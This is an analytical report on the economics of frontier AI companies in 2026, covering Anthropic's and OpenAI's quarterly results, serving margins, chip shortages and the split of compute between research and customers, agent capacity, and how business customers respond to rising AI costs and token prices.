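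Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third because it bought $5 billion of computing on short-term contracts, at much higher prices than it pays under long-term ones. Its operating expenses rose from $10.6 billion to $17.5 billion, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

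That loss includes $2 billion of charges for a programme that matches employees' donations to charity, which used no cash in the quarter. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin, which excludes those charges and stock pay, was 15%, or about $2.5 billion, compared with 19% in the second quarter. The difference between the two results implies stock pay of roughly $1.1 billion. Stock pay is a cost to shareholders, so the adjusted margin makes the company look like a better investment than it is. Excluding stock pay and the donation charges doesn't distort the picture of serving costs, because neither is spent on chips.

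Headlines about Anthropic's filing focused mostly on its net loss of $23.3 billion, which ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) led with. About $21.9 billion of the loss came from changes in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, likewise attributes the $80 billion loss in the first half to the rising value of Anthropic's shares, which made the notes that convert into them more valuable. Meanwhile, Anthropic's operations generated $6.6 billion in cash in the first nine months, compared with an outflow of $2 billion a year earlier.

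*Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, a newsletter article by Palazzolo, gives a much higher margin of 85%, which means little without a list of the costs it leaves out. It can't be the margin after all computing costs, which was 42% in the third quarter and 52% at its highest. If it were the margin on serving customers, serving would have taken about $2.5 billion of the $9.9 billion that Anthropic spent on computing in the third quarter, and the rest would have gone to research and other uses. The published totals neither confirm this nor rule it out.

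### OpenAI's results in late 2026

OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter, almost 50% more than in the second, according to press accounts of its investor briefing cited in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). The company's adjusted operating loss rose from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion. Because revenue grew faster than the loss, the adjusted operating margin improved from −150% to −109%.

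Other reports put the quarter's operating loss at $13.5 billion. The two figures are consistent because the smaller one leaves out $2.6 billion of stock pay, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026) ("OpenAI's quarterly revenue jumps nearly 50% to $10 billion, but losses are still widening"), which cites *The Wall Street Journal*.

OpenAI ended November with annualized revenue of about $50 billion, the same as two months earlier and about 20% below its internal target, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*. Annualized revenue usually means a recent period's revenue scaled up to a full year, but OpenAI declined to explain how it calculates its own. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reports that the company expects to burn $45 billion in 2026,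 about 80% more than it had forecast earlier, and another $40 billion in 2027.

Here are the two companies side by side for the third quarter, without stock pay or Anthropic's donations:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10.0 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Adjusted costs | $20.9 billion | $14.4 billion |
| Adjusted operating result | −$10.9 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin | −109% | 15% |

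OpenAI spent about 45% more than Anthropic and took in about 40% less. The revenue gap is partly due to accounting. Anthropic's revenue includes the full value of sales that cloud companies make on its behalf, while OpenAI leaves out the partner's share of some such sales. This affects the percentages but not the losses in dollars, because a company that counts a partner's share as revenue also counts it as a cost.

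Serving cost can't explain most of OpenAI's loss. If its gross margin in the third quarter was still 33%, it spent $6.7 billion on serving and $14.2 billion on everything else. Even if serving had cost nothing, OpenAI would still have lost $4.2 billion. In 2025, the latest year with a breakdown, it spent 147% of revenue on research and development and 44% on marketing. OpenAI also serves a far larger free audience, and it cut prices aggressively in 2026 to win back customers.

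A thin gross margin makes these other costs harder to cover. If OpenAI kept a third of its revenue after paying to serve its models, and its other costs stayed at $14.2 billion a quarter, it would need about $43 billion of revenue a quarter to break even. If it kept 60%, it would need about $24 billion. Serving cost therefore matters to OpenAI's finances even though it isn't the main cause of the losses.

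### Does each model pay for itself?

The accounts allow a rough test of what Altman and Amodei claim: whether one year's gross profit covers the previous year's research.

OpenAI's 2025 gross profit was $5.6 billion on the audited figures, which covered only 71% of the $7.81 billion it had spent on research and development in 2024. With The Information's 33% gross margin, it covered only 55%. After subtracting marketing costs, no gross profit would be left to cover research and development.

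It is less clear whether OpenAI's gross profit in 2026 will cover the $19.18 billion it spent on research in 2025. At its current pace, OpenAI will take in about $35 billion, so it would need a gross margin of about 55%. Sacra cites a projection of $14.1 billion for inference costs in 2026, which would give a margin of 60%, just enough. That projection may be too low, because OpenAI's spending accelerated sharply in the second half of the year.

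Anthropic does much better. It spent about $7.3 billion on computing in 2025, including both research and serving customers. In the first nine months of 2026 it took in $33.2 billion and spent $18.8 billion on computing, leaving $14.4 billion, almost twice the 2025 computing bill. Anthropic had to pay salaries out of that money, and some of the revenue came from models it developed during 2026. The surplus is still large enough to make Amodei's claim plausible for the models Anthropic built in 2025.

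This result depends a lot on timing, however. Anthropic's revenue in those nine months was 13 times that of a year earlier, so almost any past research budget would look small beside it. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, notes that Anthropic has committed to future spending on the assumption that this growth continues. If revenue levelled off while research costs kept rising, later models could fail the test that the 2025 models appear to have passed.

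### Do they sell below cost?

The Information reported that Anthropic's gross margin in 2024 was −94%, meaning that it spent $1.94 to deliver each dollar of sales, so sceptics who said then that Claude was sold below cost were right. In December 2025 Anthropic expected a margin of 40% for that year, a large improvement but 10 points below its earlier goal.

The other common argument compares cloud bills with revenue. In *This Is How Much Anthropic and Cursor Spend On Amazon Web Services*, published in his newsletter Where's Your Ed At, Zitron argued that Anthropic's Amazon bill was already using up its revenue, before counting what it paid Google. The prospectus later showed that he was right about the total, as Anthropic spent $4.4 billion on computing and took in $2.5 billion in the first nine months of 2025. But a cloud bill includes training as well as serving, so a company can spend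 more on the cloud than it earns while making money on every request.

By 2026 Anthropic had a 15% adjusted operating margin, which means that its revenue covered serving, free users, training, marketing and cash salaries combined. Serving alone must therefore have cost less than customers paid, however the company divides its chips between research and customers. The remaining doubt is whether Anthropic's suppliers, some of which are also investors, charge it less than the computing costs them. The high price Anthropic pays for short-term computing suggests that they don't do so in every case.

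The evidence for OpenAI is less direct, because the company lost money overall and some costs it recorded elsewhere could arguably be counted as serving costs. Based on its audited accounts, OpenAI would have had to record another $5.6 billion of serving costs under other headings for its 2025 gross margin to be zero. That is nearly the whole marketing budget, or more than half of the $10.59 billion that Microsoft charged for research and development. If the marketing budget included the roughly $4 billion for free users, moving that amount to the cost of revenue would still leave a gross margin of about 12%.

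Nobody has published OpenAI's gross margin for the third quarter of 2026, and the company's price cuts could have reduced it. But OpenAI would lose money on serving its models over the full year only if it spent about $35 billion on inference, two and a half times the projection that Sacra cites.

On average, both companies probably now take in more from customers than it costs to serve them, Anthropic by a wide margin and OpenAI by a narrower and less certain one. Free users and the subscribers who use the models most still cost more to serve than they pay.

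## Too few chips: research against customers

A company can profit from every request and still turn customers away because it has too few chips. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI often wanted more computing capacity than they had, and the chips they used to serve customers were largely ones their researchers also wanted.

### What a scarce chip is worth

If a provider can rent as many chips as it likes, it only has to compare the revenue from each chip with its cost. Suppose a chip rents for $2 an hour. If it runs a small model that generates 1,000 tokens a second, or 3.6 million an hour, and the provider sells them at $10 per million, the chip brings in $36 an hour. If it runs a large model that generates 100 tokens a second, sold at $50 per million, it brings in $18 an hour. Both easily cover the rent, so the provider would offer both.

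Now suppose the provider can't get more chips, and its customers would buy enough of the small model to fill every chip it has. Running the large model on a chip for an hour still earns $18, but the small model would earn $36 in that hour. The large model's price per token is five times higher, but it generates only a tenth as many tokens. The provider would therefore earn more by using the chip for the small model unless the large model's price rose to $100 per million tokens.

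Economists call the provider's lost earnings an opportunity cost. The earlier cost formula still works if we replace the rent with the most the chip could earn in another use. For the large model, a $2 rent gives a cost of $5.56 per million tokens, and $36 of lost earnings gives $100.

Customer demand for the small model is limited. If the provider has 100 chips and the small model fills only 60, the large model gets the other 40. But if the provider's researchers think an hour on a chip is worth $25 to them, they take all 40, and the provider stops selling the large model even though it earns nine times the rent on its chips. So a shortage of chips can remove a frontier model from the market even if its running cost stays the same.

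### How the laboratories divide their computing

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, roughly $5 billion of it on research and $2 billion on inference. It estimates that only about $500 million of the research spending went to the final training runs of models that OpenAI released, such as GPT-4.5. The rest paid for experiments, generating training data, basic research and other work.

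OpenAI's split for 2025 is harder to determine. Sevilla and colleagues put research and development at about $15 billion and inference at about $8.8 billion. Together these exceed the roughly $16 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing that year, a figure cited in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), so the $15 billion probably includes salaries and other research costs. Subtracting inference from $16 billion leaves about $7.2 billion for research computing. An earlier projection cited by Epoch AI put this at about $9 billion, and Microsoft alone charged OpenAI $10.59 billion for research and development, according to the audited accounts. On these figures, inference took between about 45% and 55% of OpenAI's computing.

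Here are the available estimates for several companies:

| Company and period | Research computing | Serving | Serving's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $2 billion | 29% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $7.2 to $10.6 billion | $8.8 billion | 45% to 55% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 40% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | more than $5.9 billion | less than $3.0 billion | under a third |
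| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 21% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 5% |

Epoch AI compiled the figures for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, from their stock-market filings. It took Anthropic's 2025 figures from press reports, and they add up to a little less than the $7.3 billion total in Anthropic's prospectus. The 2026 row relies on *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026), which estimates that less than a third of an $8.9 billion bill went to serving customers.

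MiniMax and Z.ai spend little on serving because they have few customers. Anthropic's case is surprising because its revenue in the first half of 2026 was more than three times its revenue for all of 2025, yet serving took a smaller share of its computing than before. Serving costs of less than $3.0 billion on revenue of $16.3 billion imply a margin above 80% on serving, close to the 85% that Palazzolo reported. Peterson's *Anthropic: Leadership and Scale* (2026), a September note from 22V Research, assumed a different split for a rough calculation, with half of Anthropic's computing sold to customers.

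Nobody has published a full breakdown of OpenAI's computing spending for 2026. According to Epoch AI, the company planned to spend about $50 billion, roughly triple its 2025 budget. If inference costs the projected $14.1 billion, it would take 28% of the $50 billion, about the same share as in 2024, though the projection may be too low.

### If chips are short, why does research get so many?

One could argue from these figures that serving doesn't limit deployment, because a company that was turning paying customers away would take chips from its researchers. If research uses two thirds of the chips and serving one third, moving a tenth of the research chips to serving would raise serving capacity by 20%.

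One reply is that long contracts fix the total number of chips, and a training run can occupy thousands of them for weeks. This explains why a company can't respond to a sudden rush of demand by renting more chips, but not why it leaves the split between research and customers unchanged for months.

Research and serving may also need different hardware. Large training runs need thousands of closely linked chips, while a provider can serve many models on smaller groups or older chips. But companies do move chips between the two. DeepSeek shifted servers from customers to research every night. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic spent years building software that assigns work among its Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD chips. Altman said OpenAI had been "forced to do a lot of unnatural things" when a new image feature brought ChatGPT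 a million users in an hour in March 2025. The company borrowed capacity from its research division and slowed the release of new features, according to UncoverAlpha's *The Era of Subsidized AI Model Usage is Over*.

A third reply is that investors fund research, so current sales don't have to pay for its chips. This is true of OpenAI, which lost $10.9 billion in the third quarter even before counting stock pay. But more money can't increase the supply of chips in the short run, and a company with billions to spend on research can outbid its own customers for them, which leaves less capacity for customers.

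Anthropic's reported revenue and costs seem to support moving chips from research to customers. Dylan Patel, the head of SemiAnalysis, said in August that the company's revenue had reached as much as $50 million per megawatt of computing, compared with a cost of $10 million to $15 million. Tunguz, a technology investor who quotes Patel, calculates a gross margin of 70% to 80% from these numbers. If a company earns $5 for each dollar of serving capacity and still gives most of its chips to researchers, it either values research extremely highly or expects the next dollar of capacity to earn much less. Extra capacity would earn less if customers already had as much as they wanted at current prices.

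If customers had all they wanted, Anthropic would have had no reason to impose limits and rush to rent more chips, but it did both in the first half of 2026. Research's large share therefore shows that the companies could have chosen to serve more customers, but it doesn't show that customers had enough.

### The shortage in 2026

Amodei said in May that Anthropic had planned for about tenfold growth in 2026 and was growing at a pace that could reach eightyfold. Parekh quotes the remark from *The New York Times* in *AI: Anthropic's AI Compute Constraints throttling growth*. Anthropic had five major outages in March, according to UncoverAlpha.

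At the same conference, Anthropic announced a deal for all the capacity of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. Anthropic said the new capacity would let some Claude Code subscribers do more coding before they hit a usage limit. This is some of the best evidence that chips were the binding constraint. Those subscribers pay a flat fee, so looser limits raised Anthropic's costs without raising its revenue from them. If the limits had been only a way to save money, new chips would not have been a reason to relax them. Competition from OpenAI's Codex may also have been a reason for the change.

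The price was high. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for Colossus 1 and part of a second site. Epoch counts Colossus 1 as about 300,000 H100-equivalents, meaning that it has the peak arithmetic speed of 300,000 H100 chips. If the fee covered that site alone, it would come to

$$\frac{\$15{,}000{,}000{,}000}{300{,}000 \times 8{,}760 \text{ hours}} = \$5.71$$

an hour for each H100-equivalent, compared with the $1.17 that an H100 cost a large cloud company that owned it in July. The true rate is lower because the fee also covers part of the second site. If that part were as large as Colossus 1, the rate would be $2.85.

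Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* calculates that SpaceX could recoup its AI infrastructure spending in under a month. That is misleading as a measure of profit because it assumes a building cost of $2.7 million per megawatt, which is almost certainly too low to include the chips.

Colossus 1 had spare capacity while another laboratory was rationing customers. According to Parekh, the capacity was available because SpaceX's AI business was reportedly getting only 11% of the theoretical output from its chips while training its Grok models, compared with more than 40% at other laboratories.

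Anthropic and OpenAI together used only about 15% to 20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Even with xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta included, the total was probably under half. The rest ran other companies' models, image and video generators, and the systems that choose advertisements and social media posts. Chips were plentiful worldwide, but other companies owned them or had already booked them.

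In the short run, a buyer who needs AI chips quickly has to outbid other buyers. Epoch reported in May that the hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen about 30% since the start of the year, and that Anthropic and OpenAI were the most likely cause.

Anthropic doesn't disclose how much extra it paid for its $5 billion of short-term capacity in the third quarter, but its accounts allow a crude estimate. At the second quarter's ratio of revenue to computing, third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion would have needed $8.2 billion of computing, $1.7 billion less than Anthropic spent. If the short-term premium explains the whole difference, the $5 billion of capacity would have cost $3.3 billion under long contracts, a premium of about 50%. Adding the $600 million that Anthropic lost to price cuts back to revenue lowers the estimate to about 40%. The true premium would be smaller if research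 took a larger share of computing in the third quarter, and larger if the second quarter also included expensive short-term capacity.

Anthropic bought a lot more computing in three months by paying more for it. This fits a market in which the cost of extra capacity rises steeply when buyers are in a hurry, rather than one with too few chips at any price. With serving margins above 80%, even a 50% premium would leave a large profit on each request, so the premium alone didn't make it unprofitable to serve more customers.

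### Commitments and physical limits

Anthropic has responded by booking capacity on an enormous scale. Its amended prospectus lists about $895.4 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Sacra breaks them down by date:

- $69.8 billion falls due in the twelve months from the end of September 2026
- about $447.5 billion, including that sum, falls due before 2031
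- nearly all of the rest falls due between 2031 and 2045

The first figure is the most useful for judging supply. Anthropic spent on computing at an annual rate of about $39 billion in the third quarter, so it has already committed to spend almost 80% more than that over the following year. The total is better evidence of what Anthropic expects than of how scarce chips are now, and it could be far too much if demand falls short.

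The commitments include up to $120.5 billion for SpaceX's capacity through 2029 and about $121.3 billion for Google's cloud. Rijo noted that the Google figure rose from $114.5 billion in the week between the prospectus and its amendment. Google, Amazon and Microsoft also sell AI products of their own, and Anthropic warns investors that they could "prioritize their own compute needs". Serving Claude competes for computing capacity with Anthropic's research and with its suppliers' products. To depend less on these suppliers, Anthropic plans to lease data centres that partners build and manage for it, under a programme called Anthropic Direct. It expects this capacity to replace the expensive short-term contracts, according to Nolan.

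Money can't speed up every part of the supply chain. The main physical limits are:

- **Memory.** AI chips need a special kind of fast memory, and only three companies make most of it: SK hynix, Samsung and Micron. All three joined Anthropic's May 2026 funding round, according to an announcement published by GIC, a Singaporean state investor. A shortage of fast memory hurts serving in particular, because memory speed usually sets how fast a chip can write.
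- **Packaging.** Manufacturers have to join the processor and its memory on a single base, and few factories can do this at the required precision.
- **Grid connections.** A large data centre uses as much electricity as a city, and a new connection to the grid can take years.

Even finished chips take time to install. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold computing power equal to about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, but only about 16 million were running, assuming a three-month delay between sale and use.

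### Has the shortage eased?

Since the autumn there have been signs that the chip shortage has eased, at least for customers. Anthropic's paid plans include Fable 5.2, despite the company's earlier doubts about capacity, and in November Anthropic and OpenAI each cut the price of its largest model by a fifth. A company that is selling all the tokens it can produce gains nothing from a lower price, so the cuts suggest that both had capacity to spare. They could also mean that the newer models take less computing per token.

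Supply is growing fast. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The same page reports that shipments of Google's TPU chips by Broadcom, which supplies them, rose about 65% in one quarter to roughly 800,000, and that their total computing power doubled. Meanwhile, demand growth has slowed. Anthropic's revenue rose 47% in the third quarter after rising 144% in the second, and OpenAI's annualized revenue was flat between September and November.

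But chips are still expensive. In September, Peterson reported new deals for Nvidia's next generation of chips at about $16 million per megawatt a year, slightly above the top of Patel's range for existing capacity. Those chips should produce more tokens per megawatt, so the cost per token may still fall. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* said in mid-November that demand for AI chips "continues to outstrip supply", and estimated that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Customers seem to face less rationing than in the spring, but the AI companies still pay high prices for the chips that eased it.

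The relief may not last. If two laboratories with a fifth of the world's chips quadruple their computing power every year while the world's total triples, their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, they can't grow faster than chip production. In May, Epoch AI expected spending on AI chips and data centres to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, nearly 1% of the world's economic output. For computing power to keep quadrupling every year, this spending would have to more than double annually, which Epoch considers feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

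### Models that developers withdraw or restrict

A developer may also keep a finished model from customers, and the reason it gives helps to show which limit is at work.

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 because of cost. It launched the model in February 2025 at $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, 30 and 15 times the price of its standard model, GPT-4o. At launch, it warned that it might not keep offering GPT-4.5 to developers. In April it announced that it would remove the model in July from its API, the service through which other companies' software uses its models, because the newer GPT-4.1 did as well or better on many tasks at much lower cost and with less delay. This closely resembles the example of the large model that loses its chip to a smaller one. Weak demand is also a plausible explanation, since few developers would pay 15 to 30 times as much for a modest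 improvement.

Anthropic restricts its Mythos models because of the danger they pose. It offers Mythos 5.1 only through programmes for trusted organisations working on cybersecurity and the life sciences. Sacra describes it as the same underlying model as Fable 5.1 with different safeguards, so the two should cost about the same to run. A shortage of chips can't explain the difference in access either, because Anthropic was selling Fable 5.1 to everyone else on the same kinds of chips. Mythos is therefore the clearest case of a limit on deployment that neither cheaper inference nor more chips would loosen.

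The effect on total use is probably small, since Fable gives everyone else most of the same abilities. Stricter enforcement of Anthropic's own rules could reduce paid use more. According to Sacra, Anthropic estimated that customers who break its usage policy or commercial terms brought in 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion.

### How many agents can run at once

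The stock of chips also puts a ceiling on how many agents can work at the same time:

$$\text{agents} = \frac{\text{chips} \times \text{tokens per second per chip}}{\text{tokens per second per agent}}.$$

The table uses Epoch AI's estimate that 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation at the end of 2025. DeepSeek's published accounts imply that an efficient model produced about 1,000 output tokens a second per chip in early 2025. No laboratory publishes this figure for its largest model, so the table also uses 100 tokens a second per chip, the speed of the large model in the example above.

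The third number is the least certain. DeepSeek's users received about 20 tokens a second, a reasonable speed for an agent that writes without stopping. But agents also wait for tests to finish and files to load. In September, Anthropic reported that about 950 Claude agents used 210 million tokens in 21 hours while searching biological data. That is only 221,000 tokens per agent, or about 3 a second, so the figure probably leaves out the cached text that agents reread, or else these agents spent most of their time waiting.

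| Chips | Tokens per second per chip | Tokens per second per agent | Agents at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 million | 1,000 | 3 | 5.3 billion |
| All 16 million | 1,000 | 20 | 800 million |
| All 16 million | 100 | 20 | 80 million |
| Half of OpenAI's 1.7 million | 1,000 | 20 | 43 million |
| Half of OpenAI's 1.7 million | 100 | 20 | 4 million |

The first three rows assume that every AI chip in the world runs only agents, so they are upper limits. The last two rows are closer to what one company could offer, since OpenAI used roughly half of its computing for serving in 2025.

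Even these figures are probably too high, because an H100-equivalent measures arithmetic speed, while agents also need memory speed to reread their long histories. Some chips would also stand idle at night, when demand falls. On the other hand, the newest linked systems produce far more tokens per chip than the older hardware behind DeepSeek's figure, which would raise the figures.

OpenAI has more than a billion weekly users. If each used an agent for one hour a day, with use spread evenly around the clock, about 42 million agents would run at once. OpenAI's serving chips at the end of 2025 could have run just about that many with the efficient model. With the large model, they could have supported about six minutes a day per user. If OpenAI's computing capacity quadruples in 2026, as Epoch AI thinks it may, that would rise to about 24 minutes.

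## What business customers do when the bill arrives

The supply of chips limits how many agents can run, but businesses would have to pay for most of those agents. In 2026 most firms used AI lightly or not at all, while a small group spent so much on it that some began to limit their employees' use.

### How many firms use AI, and how much they spend

In the US Census Bureau's regular survey of a representative sample of American businesses, 17% to 20% used AI between mid-December 2025 and early May 2026, and 20% to 23% expected to be using it within six months (*Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, 2026).

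Large firms use AI more than small ones. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that 18% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, but that those firms employed 32% of workers. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, 50% to 60% used AI. Use was also fairly shallow, as the paper found that 57% of firms using AI did so in three or fewer business functions.

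Older Census figures aren't comparable with these. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked whether firms used AI to produce goods or services, and it now asks whether they use it in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). Before that change, firms predicted their own adoption well. At the start of 2025 about 9% planned to use AI within six months, and by the end of June about that many did. In the newer survey, firms expected adoption to reach 22% within six months. The highest reading up to early May was 20%, so adoption may be running slightly behind plan, though the six months were not quite over.

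In the European Union, 20% of businesses with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% a year earlier, according to The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*. The share ranged from 42% in Denmark to 5.2% in Romania. Firms in both countries face much the same token prices, so price alone is unlikely to explain the eightfold gap. The same price is, however, harder to afford where wages are lower.

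Spending is far more concentrated than adoption. About 11,900 customers provided 74% of Anthropic's revenue over the year to September 2026, paying $26.1 billion, or about $2.2 million each. The other 40 million paid about $230 each. Some 250 customers spent more than $10 million, according to Rijo. The five largest provided about 25% of revenue in the first nine months of the year, according to Sacra, but only 21% in the third quarter, which implies roughly 29% in the first half. Some of the big accounts are probably software companies that build Claude into products for others, which would make use less concentrated than spending.

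Spending per employee varies just as widely. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that companies spend less than $75 a month on average for each employee who uses Claude's enterprise plan for work other than coding. The businesses that use AI most spend around $7,500 per employee per month, about a hundred times as much, according to figures from the corporate-card company Ramp reported in June in *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* (Landymore, 2026).

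### Budgets that ran out

Uber encouraged its employees to use AI coding tools and ranked teams by their usage on an internal leaderboard. The company reportedly spent its entire 2026 budget for those tools in four months (Angelo, 2026, *Uber burned through its entire 2026 AI budget in four months*). Uber's chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, said it was still very hard to connect the extra usage to more useful features for customers.

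Landymore mentions two more extreme cases, an employee who spent over $150,000 a month on tokens and a company that reportedly spent $500 million on Claude in one month. The second story deserves some caution because that sum would have been about an eighth of Anthropic's average monthly revenue in the second quarter, and a larger share of any earlier month's.

Surveys suggest that overspending is common, though many of them come from companies with something to sell:

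- More than half of businesses report AI costs significantly higher than they expected, according to Cawley (2026), in *Over half of businesses admit they're facing significantly higher AI costs*.
- Most senior leaders in a July survey by the consulting firm EY were reconsidering their approach because of token costs, as McWilliams (2026), in *EY Survey*, reported.
- Token costs led 89% of organisations to scale back or redesign their AI plans in 2026, according to Kelly (2026), in *'AI's price tag is starting to shape its path through the enterprise'*. This survey covered 1,500 IT leaders, and Cloudera, which sells data-management software, commissioned it.
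- An unexpected AI cost hit 62% of organisations in a report by the cost-tracking company Mavvrik, which Blake (2026), in *Enterprise AI Costs Cut Programs at 89% of Firms*, cites.

The 89% figure is the most striking of these and the hardest to interpret, because "scale back or redesign" covers both companies that cancelled a project and companies that turned on prompt caching. Companies that turned on caching may be getting as much work out of AI as before.

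Bills rose while token prices fell because companies used many more tokens, mostly for agents. According to Angelo, the research firm Gartner forecasts that running highly sophisticated models will cost AI companies 90% less in 2030 than in 2025. Gartner doesn't expect businesses' bills to fall as much, because agents will need far more tokens per task and providers will keep part of the saving.

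Poor controls made some of the overruns worse. In Deloitte's *North American CFOs cite AI cost-governance gaps in third-quarter 2026 survey*, finance chiefs at most firms said they would need several business days or longer to pause AI use that was over its limit. An employee spending $150,000 a month would spend another $20,000 in four days. Such a company may need a spending alert more than cheaper tokens.

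### Caps, cheaper models and harder bargaining

The simplest response is to cap spending. Uber limited each employee to $1,500 of tokens a month, according to Landymore, and Amazon and Meta dropped their usage leaderboards. In October, Apple cut some engineers' daily allowance from $300 to $200 (Blake, 2026, *AI Spending Cuts Hit Apple and Big Tech Engineers*). PYMNTS (2026) also reported that Apple had capped its AI spending.

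These caps are generous. At list prices, the 100-step agent job described earlier costs $3.98 on Claude Opus 5.5, so each Apple engineer could run 50 a day, and Uber's cap would allow about 18 per working day. Caps this high restrict employees who run many agents in parallel or use the most expensive settings, but most employees would never reach them.

Another response is to send easy work to cheap models, which engineers call routing. The telecoms company AT&T cut the cost of its advanced AI tasks by up to 56% this way, Blake reports. Suppose a company sends a share $s$ of its jobs to a small model that costs a fraction $r$ as much as the large one. If the small model fails on a fraction $f$ of those jobs, and the company then repeats them on the large model, it saves

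$$s(1 - r - f)$$

of its original bill. The agent job costs $0.55 on Claude Haiku 5.5, so $r$ is about 0.14. Routing half of all jobs would save 43% if Haiku never failed, and 33% if it failed on a fifth of them. This leaves out the time that people spend noticing the failures.

AT&T plans to raise the share of its AI work that runs on open-source models from 40% to between 60% and 70%. One person told Axios by email that some of these models were as good as the paid ones "without the price tag". Cursor, which makes a popular coding tool, built its Composer 2.5 model on an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, according to Sacra.

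Customers sometimes switch AI suppliers for reasons other than cost. Microsoft reportedly cancelled most of its direct licences for Claude Code in May and moved its engineers to GitHub Copilot, but Microsoft owns GitHub and had an obvious reason to prefer its own product. Sacra cites a *Forbes* report that Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, moved much of its spending from Anthropic to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product.

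Large customers can also bargain. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic has been offering discounts on tokens to businesses that sign multi-year contracts with fixed minimum spending. Most customers have made no such commitment, and many can cut their use with little or no notice. At the end of September, Anthropic had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, less than it had taken in over the previous three months.

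Anthropic's customers could have acted quickly on their complaints, but in total they didn't spend less. The company's revenue rose 47% in the quarter after the wave of caps in May and June. Its net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning that existing customers were spending about nine times as much as they had a year earlier. Revenue had grown 144% the quarter before, and the caps may explain part of the slowdown, but a company with annualized revenue in the tens of billions could hardly have kept growing that fast anyway.

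### Price elasticity

Economists measure how strongly buyers respond to price with the price elasticity of demand, the percentage fall in use that goes with a 1% rise in price. If the elasticity $\varepsilon$ is constant, use and spending are

$$Q = A P^{-\varepsilon}, \qquad PQ = A P^{1-\varepsilon},$$

where $P$ is the price and $A$ captures everything else that affects demand. When the price falls, use always rises, but spending rises only if $\varepsilon$ is above 1. An elasticity near zero would mean that something other than price limits use. A high one would mean that price is a serious obstacle.

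Two estimates from 2025 differ widely on how strongly use responds to cost. Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, compared the tks that business customers sent to its models and found that a 1% higher cost went with about 0.29% less use, an elasticity of 0.29. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, by Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, studied model marketplaces and put the short-run elasticity slightly above 1. The table uses 1.1 for the second estimate and shows what each elasticity implies if token prices halve, and if the cost of a task falls by 40%. According to Rijo, Anthropic's share prospectus gives 40% as the saving customers made per task with Opus 5.5 compared with Opus 5.

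| Elasticity | Use after prices halve | Spending after prices halve | Use after a 40% cut | Spending after a 40% cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.29 | +22% | −39% | +16% | −30% |
| 1.1 | +114% | +7% | +75% | +5% |

If the price elasticity of demand is 0.29, cheaper inference would increase deployment only a little and would badly hurt the companies selling it. If it is 1.1, halving prices would more than double use and slightly raise revenue.

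The lower estimate probably understates how buyers respond to price, because it compares different tasks and not the same task at different prices. Expensive tasks are often expensive because they involve long documents or a lot of code, and companies may use AI heavily for such work because it is valuable. Write the use of task $i$ as

$$\ln Q_i = a - \varepsilon \ln P_i + v_i,$$

where $v_i$ is the effect of the task's value. If $v_i$ rises on average by $\delta$ for each unit rise in $\ln P_i$, a comparison across tasks that ignores value will estimate $\varepsilon - \delta$. A true elasticity of 1.1 would look like 0.29 if tasks that cost 1% more were valuable enough to attract 0.81% more use at the same price. Statistical controls for the type of task can reduce this error but are unlikely to remove it.

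Marketplace estimates can overstate how much lower prices increase total use. Developers on OpenRouter can change models within minutes, so cutting one model's price may draw customers from rival models without adding much to total use. But short-run estimates leave out companies that would take a year to build new products around cheaper tokens.

OpenRouter's own totals show how misleading a simple before-and-after comparison can be. Use of paid tokens rose 44-fold in 2026 while the average price fell by 83%, according to the EconoTimes report mentioned earlier. Taken at face value, this gives an elasticity of

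$$\frac{\ln 44}{\ln (1/0.17)} \approx 2.1.$$

But the spread of agents, which lowered the platform's average price without any cut in list prices, also raised the number of tokens.

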